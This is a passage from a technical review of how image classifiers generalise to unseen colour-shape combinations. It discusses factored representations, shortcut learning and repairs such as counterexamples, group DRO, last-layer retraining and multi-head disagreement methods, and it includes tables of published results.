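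The second phase is the most useful for locating the fault, because the probe succeeds where the network fails. But the probe was trained on every combination and the network wasn't, so the result fits the second row of the earlier table and doesn't prove that the last layer is at fault. The rise in R² doesn't show that factored features caused the success either, because coverage increased at the same time and could have improved R² and accuracy separately. To test this, an experimenter could compare networks trained on the same combinations from different seeds, or use the intervention described above.

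When repeating the angle measurement, it is better to average the absolute values of the cosines, because the printed formula averages signed values, which can cancel. If the vectors for each factor sum to zero and all have the same length, the signed average is exactly 0 whatever the angles are.

### Whether two partners per value are enough

If features are perfectly linearly factored, a few combinations determine all the rest. In a proposition about n colours and n shapes, Uselis and colleagues claim that seeing each colour with two shapes, and each shape with two colours, is enough to build a linear classifier that gets all n(n − 2) unseen combinations right. They assume that the colour and shape vectors together span 2n − 1 dimensions, so that a linear classifier can tell the factors apart.

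The proof averages the features within each trained combination. Each average gives one equation, such as

u(red) + v(circle) = average for red circles.

Two partners per value give 2n equations for 2n unknown vectors. The paper says these equations are independent, but one always follows from the others, so the solution is not unique. We could add any vector to every colour vector and subtract it from every shape vector. This doesn't matter for the proposition, because the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector stays the same.

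A more serious limit is that the proof covers only one pattern of training combinations, the cyclic grid. With four colours and four shapes, another pattern also gives every value two partners:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | withheld | withheld |
| Blue | train | train | withheld | withheld |
| Green | withheld | withheld | train | train |
| Yellow | withheld | withheld | train | train |

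The two blocks have no colour or shape in common, so we can add any vector t to red and blue and subtract it from square and circle without changing any of the eight trained averages. But this moves the calculated position of a red triangle by t, so the training data don't determine that position, or the positions of the other seven withheld combinations. Each block gives only three independent equations, for a total of six, while the cyclic grid gives seven.

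The labels have the same gap. Suppose a classifier calculates its triangle score by starting with 1 − t for triangles, −t for stars and 0 for other shapes, then adding t if the object is green or yellow. For any value of t, every training triangle scores exactly 1 and every other training object scores 0. But a red triangle scores 1 − t, which could be any number.

The proposition's method therefore works for every combination only if the trained combinations are connected. To check this, we can draw a dot for each colour and each shape, and join two dots if that pair occurs in training. The combinations are connected if we can get from any dot to any other along the lines. In the cyclic grid, the path from red to triangle goes through circle and blue, which gives the sum used earlier for red triangle. The six-cell grid for three colours and three shapes is always connected, but a design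 with four or more values may not be.

A design can be connected even when some values have only one partner. For example, red in all four shapes plus squares in the other three colours makes seven combinations that connect every dot, although blue, green and yellow appear only as squares.

The proposition also shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Ordinary training may find a different one, even with perfectly factored features. In the six-cell grid, suppose each shape's score is 5 for objects of that shape and −5 for the others, and the triangle score drops by another 11 if the object is red. This linear classifier gets all six trained combinations right, because no training object is a red triangle. But it misclassifies a red triangle, giving −6 to "triangle" and −5 to both other shapes.

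### Whether success requires factored features

Factored features can make generalisation easy, and Uselis and colleagues (2026) argue that under certain conditions a network can't generalise without them. In their setting, each of m factors has two values. The features stay fixed, and only a linear classifier on top of them is retrained, using gradient descent on the logistic loss (the two-class form of cross-entropy). The training set may be any 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, which is just over half of them, or any one combination together with the m others that differ from it in a single factor.

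The paper then sets three requirements for the classifier. Divisibility means it can give every combination of answers. Transferability means it is right on all combinations, whichever allowed training set it used. Stability means it assigns the same probabilities whichever of those sets it used. If all three hold, the features must be linearly factored, and the change in the features caused by one factor must be at right angles to the change caused by any other.

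The argument uses the max-margin classifier, which the trained classifier approaches over long training. If a training set has only one square, such as blue circle, red circle and blue square, that square must lie exactly on the margin. Stability requires the same classifier for every allowed training set, so the argument can be repeated with each combination as the only example of its shape, and all of them must lie exactly on the margin. The shape score therefore takes one value for all squares and another for all circles, whatever their colour. Since the max-margin direction also runs along the line from a circle to the square of the same colour, a change of colour must be at right angles to that line.

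The two-feature example meets these conditions when red squares are at (3, 5). Moving them to (3, 6) breaks the sum, so the features are no longer linearly factored. But a max-margin classifier trained on any three of the four combinations still gets the fourth right, for both colour and shape. Only its probabilities depend on which three it was trained on. The "requires" in the title therefore depends on stability, which the paper calls an idealisation. A network can score 100% on unseen combinations without meeting that condition.

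The paper also proves the converse, that factored features at right angles are enough for success in this two-value setting. Neither result covers a network trained from scratch on each set, because its features would change along with the classifier.

### How a classifier can fail on well-organised features

In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) also study fixed features, but ask what a classifier will learn from them. They use kernel models, which make a prediction for a new image from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images. They assume that the similarity of two images depends only on how many factor values they share, so a red circle is as similar to a blue circle as to a red square.

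Under this assumption, the score for a trained combination is

f(colour) + g(shape) + h(colour, shape).

The last term lets the model memorise individual combinations. It disappears for a combination that never occurred in training, leaving only f(colour) + g(shape). With two factors, the model can therefore generalise to new combinations only if the correct scores also have this form.

Even then, it can go wrong in two ways. Lippl and Stachenfeld call the first a *memorization leak*. Training spreads the weights over all three terms, so part of what the model learned sits in h and is lost on new combinations. In one of their tasks, the model has to add two numbers between −4 and 4, and its training pairs all contain at least one of w chosen numbers, whose average is zero. The model's answers on new pairs shrink by the factor

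wS / (1 + (w − 2)S),

where S measures how strongly the features represent each single number, with a maximum of 0.5 when they don't represent pairs at all. With S = 0.4 and w = 1, the factor is 2/3, so the model answers 4 when the correct sum is 6. With w = 3, it is 0.86.

The second is a *shortcut bias*. A context value determines which of two other features decides the category. In the hardest version, the context alone predicts two-thirds of the training answers. Depending on the features, the kernel models scored either 100% or 0% on the withheld combinations. The models that scored 0% relied on the context and memorised the remaining training cases.

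Trained networks behaved similarly on images made by joining handwritten digits or small photographs. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all gave shrunken answers on new sums and scored below chance on the hardest context task. The theory predicts the direction of these effects but does not bound their size.

We can apply the same kind of model to the six-cell grid. Suppose an image has a similarity of 1 to others of the same combination, 0.4 to those that share only its colour or only its shape, and 0 to the rest. A kernel model that fits the training labels exactly gives a red triangle a score of 0.74 for "triangle" and 0.07 for each of the other shapes. The leak shrinks the correct score from 1, but "triangle" still scores highest, so the answer is right.

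Now suppose that sharing a colour gives two objects a similarity of 0.3, while sharing a shape gives only 0.05. This breaks Lippl and Stachenfeld's assumption but fits the evidence that networks extract colour more easily. The score for "triangle" falls to 0.11, while "square" and "circle" each get 0.20 because the red objects in training were squares and circles. The colour answer is still correct, with 0.46 for red and 0.03 for each other colour. The model gets one factor right and the other wrong, as the networks trained by Uselis and colleagues often did. Unequal availability can therefore cause such errors even when colour alone can't predict the training labels, though those networks may have failed for a different reason.

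### How factored features form during training

The features in a real network change as it learns. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) derives exact equations for this process in a simple case. The equations track α, the cosine of the angle between the change in features from a red circle to a red square and the change from a blue circle to a blue square. If α is 1, the two changes point the same way. In the two-feature example, α is 1 when red squares are at (3, 5) and about −0.32 when they are at (5, 2).

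This cosine predicts how well a shape probe trained on red objects will work on blue ones. If the probe's scores for blue objects are roughly normally distributed, its error rate is about

Φ(−αd/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, divided by the spread of the scores. With d = 4, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. The formula places the threshold midway between blue squares and blue circles. An experimenter who has withheld blue squares can't know where that is, so a real probe may do worse.

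The exact solutions assume two factors with two values each, equal numbers of all four combinations in training, and a network with no activation functions. They also assume that the last layer is always at its best setting for the current features, and that the data treat the two values of each factor symmetrically. The final alignment is then

α = (1 − √(r_x r_y)) / (1 + √(r_x r_y)).

Here r_x is the ratio of the part of the images that depends on colour and shape jointly to the part that depends on shape alone, and r_y is the same ratio for the labels. With one output for colour and one for shape, r_y is 0 and α reaches 1. With one output per combination, r_y is 1, so α depends on the images and would be only 0.33 for r_x = 0.25. This suggests that outputs such as "red square" can harm the features as well as the last layer.

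Yang and colleagues also find that alignment peaks closer to 1 when the initial weights are small, and that deeper networks end up better aligned if the labels are more factored than the images. Small ResNets trained on Shapes3D showed both patterns over 20 seeds.

For very wide two-layer networks, the paper proves that two common types of activation function can't improve a positive alignment and generally weaken it. A probe may therefore generalise better if it uses the features from just before the activation function. With ReLU units, even separate outputs for colour and shape guarantee an alignment of 1 only if r_x is at most 1.

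In DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, Yang and colleagues removed the activation function from the block just before the features they measured. Alignment for shape improved or stayed the same in every layer. They measured the features, not the model's answers, so better alignment means that a probe can read shape from the features more easily, but the model itself may be no more accurate.

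## Changing the data or the training, and checking that it worked

When colour and shape are fully correlated in the training set, the labels fit the colour rule and the shape rule equally well, so any repair has to add more information or an assumption about which cue matters. For example, drawing every shape in grey is appropriate only if colour is irrelevant, because a classifier trained on those images couldn't learn to sort by colour. The table lists the main repairs and what each one needs when shape is the intended cue.

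| Repair | What the experimenter has to supply |
|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Labelled images in which colour and shape disagree |
| A separate source set | Labelled images of other objects with independent factors, and a decision about which factor each output should use |
| Group-robust training | The colour of every training image, and some images in which colour and shape disagree |
| Last-layer retraining | A small labelled set balanced across combinations, and features that still contain shape |
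| Learning several rules | Unlabelled images in which colour and shape disagree, and a way to choose between the rules |

### A few exceptions of every kind, or many of a few kinds

The most direct repair is to add counterexamples to the training data, which a generator can produce easily. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of adding them. Its generator draws handwritten digits and can vary six factors independently: position, hue, lightness, scale, shape and texture. The network predicts one factor while another acts as the possible shortcut, which gives 30 pairings. Each experiment uses three values per factor and 43,740 training images, and the results are averages over five random choices of values.

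The first training set contained three combinations, in which the two features were fully correlated. Other training sets added one, two or three more combinations, and all the combinations in a set were equally common. When a ResNet-18 had to predict scale, with hue as the shortcut, its accuracy on unseen combinations rose from 1% with no additions to 19% with one, 42% with two and 53% with three. For some pairings, such as texture with hue or shape with position, the network still relied on the shortcut after three additions.

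In the other design, every combination occurred in training, but the six conflicting ones together made up only 5%, 10% or 20% of the images. When the target was shape and the shortcut was hue, including the conflicting combinations at 5% raised accuracy on them from 0% to 98%. At 10% or more, ResNet-18 was vulnerable to shortcuts only when the target was texture, which it predicted with just 62% accuracy even without a shortcut.

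The number of counterexamples can't explain the difference. Three added combinations make up half of the training set, or 21,870 images, while the 5% of exceptions make up 2,187 images. But those 2,187 images cover all six conflicting combinations, with about 364 images each if spread evenly. The tests also differ in difficulty, because a network trained with 5% exceptions has already seen the test combinations and could pass by learning each one separately.

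Counterexamples for some labels also did little to improve predictions for others. In one experiment, the digits 3 and 4 each appeared in red and green in the training data, but every 2 was blue. Eulig and colleagues tested the network on red and green 2s to see whether it had learned from the other digits that colour was unreliable. Across the pairings of factors tested this way, ResNet-18 improved over training on the fully correlated set by 27 percentage points (standard deviation 21) when predicting lightness, and by no more than 2 points when predicting any other factor.

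A network can fail this way because it will get every training image right if it labels everything blue as 2 and uses shape only to separate 3s from 4s. An experimenter who wants to remove the shortcut should therefore supply counterexamples for every label. Covering more of the possible combinations helps with new ones, as described earlier, but if the added combinations are chosen at random, some colours may still occur with only one shape.

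Randomly recolouring the training images also breaks the link between colour and the label. Eulig and colleagues warn that such augmentation makes a network insensitive to the factor it randomises, which is a problem if the network needs that factor for something else.

### Learning the factors from other images

Sometimes the experimenter can't get counterexamples for the objects of interest. *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors* (Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues, 2022) instead used a separate, generated *source set* of 50 non-animal shapes in 12 colours, with varied texture, lightness and background. All combinations were equally likely, and every factor had a label.

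They trained the network on this set together with a fully correlated *target set*, such as animal silhouettes in which each animal had its own colour. The network produced a separate vector for each factor, trained with the source labels to predict that factor. For the target images, one output took the colour vector as input and another took the shape vector. In the most successful version, errors on the target images could change these outputs but not the vectors, so the correlation in the target set couldn't affect the vectors.

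The table gives the percentage of target images for which both the colour and the object were right, averaged over six seeds. "Seen" and "unseen" refer to whether a combination appeared in the target training set.

| Target images | Seen, no source set | Unseen, no source set | Seen, with source set | Unseen, with source set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal silhouettes | 95.2 | 0.8 | 56.3 | 32.6 |
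| Recoloured fruit photographs | 100 | 2.9 | 95.5 | 40.7 |
| Rendered simple solids | 100 | 2.2 | 89.5 | 19.6 |
| Clothing photographs | 92.7 | 1.8 | 32.7 | 17.0 |

The repair raised accuracy on unseen combinations in every case, though the best score was still only 40.7%. For animals and clothing, it also greatly reduced accuracy on seen combinations. Both accuracies need to be reported, because a reader who saw only the unseen scores would miss this drop.

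The extra images weren't enough by themselves. With the same source set, accuracy on unseen combinations was 2.2% or lower when all the factors shared one vector. The separation was also incomplete. A linear classifier could identify which of ten animals was in the picture from the colour vector 46% of the time, compared with 77% when errors on the target images could change the vectors.

The experimenter also has to decide that the object output should use the shape vector. If it used the colour vector instead, the same method would train a colour classifier, so this decision supplies the information missing from the labels. When each object appeared in at least two colours, Saranrittichai and colleagues could have the network learn the connection. On the fruit photographs, the network then scored 32.7% on unseen combinations, compared with 36.3% when they set the connection by hand. In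 some runs it connected fruit type to texture instead of shape, which is reasonable because both identify the fruit.

### Making the shortcut unreliable early in training

Counterexamples might also work if the network sees them only at the start, before it has learned the shortcut. Park and colleagues tested this with four shapes and four textures, using shape as the label. With a strong texture shortcut, a small convolutional network trained in the usual way scored 89.4% on images that kept the training correlation, but only 5.6% when shape and texture conflicted. It gave the texture's label on 87.9% of the conflict images.

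Training first on random textures raised conflict accuracy to 0.812 and cut the share of texture answers to 0.102, while accuracy on the matched images barely changed, at 0.877. A small vision transformer's conflict accuracy was 0.038 after ordinary training and 0.643 after training first on a mixture of images that emphasised structure over texture.

Park and colleagues tested whether poor early vision might have the same effect, an idea from research on early blindness, and found that it didn't. When they degraded the images but left texture as a perfect predictor, simple classifiers trained on fixed features of textured digits had a conflict accuracy of 0.038. With clear images and the same perfect correlation, the score was 0.005, and with a match probability of 0.5 it was 0.505. Blurring an image makes texture harder to detect, but if texture still predicts every label, training still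 favors using it.

Making the texture fainter helped on its own, but less than making it unreliable. On CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with a texture, reducing the overlay's strength from 0.50 to 0.15 raised conflict accuracy from 0.078 to 0.282 when the texture always matched the label. At a match probability of 0.1, where the texture carries no information about the ten classes, the same reduction raised conflict accuracy from 0.520 to 0.704.

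These classifiers used fixed features, so they can't show what happens when a network learns its features under one correlation and then trains under another. Park and colleagues tested that in two further experiments. They trained a small convolutional network on textured digits at a chosen match probability, then for one epoch on images in which texture was a strong shortcut. Its conflict accuracy was 0.633 when the match probability in early training was 0.25, 0.125 when it was 0.75, and 0.032 when it was 1. A small attention-based network scored higher, reaching 0.954 when the early match probability was 0.25 and 0.480 when it was 1.

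On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 lost the benefit of early training almost as soon as they continued training on shortcut-rich images. The table gives their average conflict accuracy, with three seeds per network.

| Match probability in early training | Before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305 | 0.047 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.243 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
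| 0.50 | 0.154 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1, with degraded images | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

In the top row, the share of texture answers rose from 0.068 to 0.827 in one epoch. Park and colleagues conclude that the shortcut has to stay unreliable throughout training, because making it unreliable at the start only reduces or delays its use.

The effect of early training may have lasted longer with digits because the network had learned the intended cue better. A network that already recognises nearly every digit makes few errors on the later images, so little error signal remains to teach it texture. The CIFAR-10 networks, with a conflict accuracy of only 0.305, still made many errors that learning texture could remove. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in their images and architectures. Training the CIFAR-10 networks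 for longer before introducing the shortcut could test it.

### Using group labels or a small balanced set

When the training set already contains some exceptions, the experimenter can give them more weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, first divides the images into groups, such as red squares and red circles. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. Group DRO instead minimises

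max over groups g of (average loss in group g),

so a low loss on the common groups can't make up for a high loss on a rare one. In practice, training keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

For example, a dataset of 6,000 images might match colour to shape 90% of the time, with 1,800 images in each of the three matching groups and 100 in each of the six mismatched groups. A rule that predicts shape from colour is wrong on only 10% of the images, but these include every image in the mismatched groups, so its worst-group error is 100%. A rule that uses shape itself makes no errors in any group.

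To use this method, the experimenter must know before training that colour is the likely shortcut and label the colour of every image. A generator supplies those labels automatically, but the experimenter still has to choose which factors define the groups. If size is also a shortcut and the groups record only colour and shape, group DRO doesn't directly penalise the use of size. A large network can also memorise the 600 exceptions and bring the loss in every group to zero without learning shape. The method therefore usually needs a limit on memorisation, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping.

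In a fully correlated set, the six mismatched groups are empty. The colour rule makes no errors in the remaining groups, so nothing in the group DRO objective favours shape. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) confirmed this with Shah and colleagues' images, which pair a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always matched the vehicle in training, group DRO did no better than guessing on images in which the pairings varied.

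Some methods try to find the exceptions without group labels. One, *Just Train Twice*, trains a network, gives extra weight to the images it got wrong, and trains again. In a fully correlated set, a network that uses the shortcut gets every image right, so again there is nothing to reweight. Even when exceptions exist, such methods may need group labels to choose their settings. Lee and colleagues cite results on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Just Train Twice's worst-group accuracy was 86.7% when the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, and 62.5% when they chose by average accuracy.

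*Last-layer retraining* needs fewer group labels. The experimenter trains a network as usual, freezes its features, and fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which every combination is equally common. In the running example, this set could contain ten images of each of the nine colour-shape combinations. Colour does not predict the label in those 90 images, so the new layer has to use shape.

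This is the same procedure as training a linear probe on every combination, so the probe's score shows in advance whether the repair can work. It will fail if the features no longer contain shape in a form that a linear layer can use. To find out whether the repair carries over to new combinations, the experimenter has to leave some out of the retraining set. (The soft labels described earlier can also repair a network through its last layer alone.)

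### Learning several rules and choosing one

A different approach is to accept that the labels allow several rules, train a network to learn more than one of them, and ask a person which is right. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, uses one set of features with two or more *heads*, which are separate output layers. Every head learns to predict the training labels. The heads also receive unlabelled images that include conflicting combinations, and training encourages them to give different answers there. The loss has three parts:

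label error of every head + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × imbalance in each head's answers.

The first part uses the labelled images and the other two use the unlabelled ones. Mutual information measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's. The last part penalizes a head for giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

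In a small version of the running example, red squares are labelled 1 and blue circles are labelled 2. Red circles and blue squares are unlabelled, so four rules fit the labels. If all four combinations are equally common in the unlabelled set, two heads that both follow colour share 1 bit of information. A colour head and a shape head share none, because knowing an object's colour doesn't help predict its shape. No other pair of the four rules shares zero information, so the penalty is lowest for the two rules a person would name.

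With three colours and three shapes, the penalty does less to single out the shape rule. If one head follows colour, the other must use all three labels equally often within each colour to share no information with it. The training labels fix the answer for one shape in each colour, and the other two labels can go to the remaining shapes in either order. That leaves 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules with no shared information, including the shape rule. DivDis would have to rely on the network's tendency to learn simple rules to avoid the other seven.

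After training, a person labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets them right. One red triangle labelled 3 would be enough to choose the head that uses shape over the one that uses colour. This is better than labelling images on which an ordinary network is unsure. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows in a simple two-feature example that a classifier that has learned a shortcut can be highly confident on the images it gets wrong, so choosing images by its uncertainty would miss them.

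Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between heads by looking at heat maps of the image regions each one uses. This worked for the digit-and-vehicle pictures, where the cues occupy separate halves of the image. It would be less useful for a red triangle, since the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels.

On the fully correlated version of the digit-and-vehicle task, DivDis scored over 75%, where guessing gives 50%. On a fully correlated version of Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 82.4%. Training two networks independently and choosing the better one gave only 36.0%, which suggests that different random seeds don't make the networks differ enough for this method to work.

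DivDis with four labelled images from the new distribution outperformed last-layer retraining with 128. But DivDis also used unlabelled images from that distribution, which last-layer retraining didn't use, so the comparison is uneven.

### How the unlabelled images affect the result

How well these methods work depends on how often the cues conflict in the unlabelled set, a share called the *mix rate*. Suppose only 10% of the unlabelled images are red circles or blue squares, split evenly, and the rest are equal numbers of red squares and blue circles. A correct colour head and a correct shape head then agree on 90% of the images, and their predictions share 0.53 bits of mutual information. DivDis penalises this correct pair and pushes the heads to disagree on images where they should agree.

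*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduced D-BAT, a related method that trains one model and then a second that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on images from a different distribution. D-BAT makes a stronger assumption than DivDis, because the correct pair of rules disagrees on every unlabelled image only if the mix rate is 100%.

The company Aligned AI built the HappyFaces benchmark for this problem. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. Face and word always agree in the labelled images but sometimes conflict in the unlabelled ones, and the task is to learn one classifier for the expression and another for the text. The fewer conflicting images a method needs, the better. A score of 75% doesn't show success if all four pairings are equally common in the test, because a classifier can get the agreeing half right and guess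 on the rest.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption about the mix rate. The experimenter sets a minimum share of images whose cues conflict. ACE selects that share of the images, choosing those on which the heads already disagree most, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on only those. The correct pair of rules has zero loss as long as the minimum is no higher than the true share. A higher minimum forces the heads to disagree on images where the cues agree.

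The experiments covered six fully correlated datasets of images, text or simple points, with mix rates from 10% to 100% and three seeds per setting. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 50% and D-BAT at 100%, as their assumptions predict. ACE with a minimum of 10% did best when the true mix rate was 10%, and ACE with a minimum of 50% did best at 50% and above but poorly below that. *Unraveling the key components of OOD generalization via diversification* also found that such methods are highly sensitive to the unlabelled data.

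ACE also worked when the training set contained exceptions. The table gives results on the original Waterbirds set, where both heads trained on the bird labels.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, minimum 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
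| ACE, minimum 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The minimum matters a great deal here too. Daniels and colleagues suggest raising it until the loss on held-out images gets clearly worse, but they chose that cut-off using information about the true mix rate and test scores. They also warn that heads may learn to disagree about an unrelated feature. DivDis scored 67.7% in the worst group here but 81.0% in Lee and colleagues' experiments, even when Lee and colleagues chose its settings by average accuracy, so comparing methods across papers requires caution.

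*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a way to train models that disagree without using a separate unlabelled set. But a fully correlated set of generated shapes has no conflicting images to show where the rules differ, so the method would depend more on its assumptions.

### Checking the repair

A repair also needs to be tested on cues it didn't target. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a cue, their networks switched to size. A network trained on randomly coloured shapes could do the same, so its low colour-choice rate doesn't show that it uses shape. The experimenter can make a separate conflict set for each factor in the generator, including nuisance factors such as position, and compare the cue-choice rates before and after the repair. For a method with several heads, this also helps show whether the chosen head learned shape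 or another feature that matched shape in the few images the person labelled.

The CIFAR-10 networks' conflict accuracy fell from 0.305 to 0.047 during the shortcut-rich phase, and testing them only before that phase would have missed the fall. If anyone may later fine-tune a network on data that contain the shortcut, the experimenter should fine-tune it on such data and measure conflict accuracy after one epoch and again after several more.

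A repaired network may rely less on colour only because it has learned less overall, so it should be compared with a network of equal in-distribution accuracy. Park and colleagues compared classifiers with similar scores on matched images. Using features from one vision transformer, a classifier trained at a match probability of 0.5 scored 0.894 on matched images and 0.725 on conflict images, while another, trained on degraded images with a perfect correlation, scored 0.891 and 0.037.

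But the two matched scores come from different tests, each with the same correlation as its classifier's training set. A texture rule could score 100% on the second but only 50% on the first, so equal scores don't mean the classifiers learned equally well. It is better to give the original and repaired networks the same in-distribution test, save copies of each during training, and compare conflict accuracy between copies with similar scores. If the repaired network never reaches the original's accuracy, as with the animal silhouettes, the report should give both scores.

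The feature combinations used for the final test should not inform any choice, including the learning rate, the stopping point, the strength of a penalty and which head to keep. Daniels and colleagues matched heads to cues using labelled test data, so their main comparison measures how good the best assignment was, not how reliably a person would find it.

If the unlabelled set contains red triangles, the network has trained on them, even without their labels, so they can no longer be used to test how it handles a new combination. But leaving them out can cause a problem for DivDis. Suppose the unlabelled set has equal numbers of the six combinations from the earlier checklist, without red triangles, blue squares or green circles. A correct colour head and a correct shape head then share 0.58 bits. If the second head followed shape except that it gave blue triangles label 1, the two would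 share only 0.46 bits, so the mutual-information penalty would favour the mistake. The penalty on unbalanced answers would favour the correct shape head, and the result would depend on the strengths of the two penalties.

With four colours and four shapes, the sixteen combinations can be divided into four sets of four, each containing every colour and every shape once. The experimenter can use one set as the fully correlated training data, a second for counterexamples or unlabelled conflict images, and a third to choose the settings and the head. The fourth stays unused until only one network is left to test.

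## How far the findings hold for natural images and large pretrained models

Suppose a small network trained on red squares, blue circles and green triangles classifies a red triangle by its colour. A deployed image model might share a tendency that causes this error, such as relying on whichever predictive cue is easiest to extract. Its accuracy might also fall to near zero on new combinations. Evidence that other models share the tendency doesn't show that their accuracy will fall as far.

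The warning is worth taking seriously mainly because a generator lets the experimenter find the cause of a failure. Uselis and colleagues (2025) chose simple images for this reason, and argue that networks that do poorly with two factors would probably do worse with more. Similar failures occur outside drawn shapes. Networks' predictions followed the texture that Park and colleagues laid over CIFAR-10 photographs, and Schott and colleagues' ResNet-50 did about as badly on crude renderings of a robot arm as on photographs of it.

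The findings may not hold for photographs, which vary in far more ways than a generator allows and whose features depend on one another. Burgert and colleagues say this is why no edit to a photograph isolates one feature completely. A large model has also seen familiar colours and shapes in many pairings, while the small network saw only three kinds of object. A model trained on photographs may also misread a drawn red triangle because it is a drawing. Kim and colleagues recount that sketches and similar images were first considered for the best-known test of shape against texture, but ordinary convolutional networks performed poorly on the unfamiliar style. Testing the model on drawings of common combinations first would show whether style is the problem.

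### Texture and shape in ImageNet models

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used a style-transfer program to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tended to label these images by texture, while people tended to label them by shape. The result became widely known as evidence that these networks have a built-in texture bias.

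Burgert and colleagues object to the way the test presented shape and texture. The texture often included colour and pieces of outline. It also covered both the object and the background, and a larger area can be enough for a cue to determine the answer. The people in the experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards answering by shape.

A forced choice can mislead even when the images are good. Suppose a network adds 5 points to "clock" for a clock's texture and 4 points to "aeroplane" for an aeroplane's outline, and needs only 3 points to recognise either. It answers "clock" on every image that combines the two, so its texture preference is 100%, even though it can recognise every aeroplane from the outline alone.

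Burgert and colleagues instead measured dependence by removing one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They smoothed away fine texture, removed colour, or cut the image into squares and shuffled them. A three-by-three grid disrupts the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid also breaks up smaller parts. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each. The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs. The network designs date from 2015 to 2021.

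| | Coarse shuffle | Fine shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, because the fine shuffle reduced performance the most. But the edits weren't equally strong. The paper reports that, at similar settings, smoothing left 52% of the texture while the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Correcting for such differences reversed the conclusion of the tests by Jiang and colleagues described earlier. Burgert and colleagues also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently. Such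 photographs probably contain several strong cues, so losing one may matter less than it would in a typical photograph.

Figures are safer to compare within a column, because each column covers a single edit. The ResNet-50 with basic training lost more accuracy than people did from every edit, a difference that a single scale from "texture" to "shape" can't capture. Modern training more than doubled the accuracy it kept after the fine shuffle, with the same architecture.

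Kim and colleagues tried to repair the measurement by presenting each cue in a pure form. They collected 6,000 images from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. Their score for each cue, called sensitivity, is the average over images of

1 / (rank of the correct label among all the network's answers).

If the correct label ranks first, second and fourth on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3, or 0.58. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had a texture preference of 0.77 on the 2018 images and 0.49 on the new ones.

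They report the sensitivities as well as the ratio, which matters because a network's preference for shape can grow while its vision gets worse overall. As they cut the precision of ResNet weights from 32 bits to 2, sensitivity to both cues fell on the new images. The 2018 test showed only a growing preference for shape, which many researchers would read as a sign that the networks were becoming more human-like.

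However, a texture preference of 0.49 on the new test means only that the ResNet-50 ranked the right label about equally well for pure shapes and pure textures. It doesn't show which label the model would choose if the cues conflicted, and the score may also depend on whether hourglasses are easier or harder to recognize than strawberries. Kim and colleagues judge their test partly by whether it gives the expected results, such as a stronger shape preference after training designed to promote shape, so agreement with those expectations isn't independent evidence for them.

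The 2018 result still holds for ordinary ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, which give the texture's label more often than the shape's on those particular images, even when every label is allowed. But the claim that convolution itself causes a texture bias doesn't hold, because changes in training alter the result so much. The dispute offers some support for the mechanism in studies of generated shapes, since networks tended to follow the cue that filled more of the image. It gives no support for assuming that an effect will be the same size elsewhere, because one network design's preference went from strong to absent when the images and the scoring changed.

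### Why the order of cues doesn't carry over

In the dSprites experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, networks almost always relied on colour over the other cues. Burgert and colleagues found much less reliance on colour in photographs, where a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 92% of its accuracy after all colour was removed. When they removed two cues at once and left only colour, accuracy nearly vanished.

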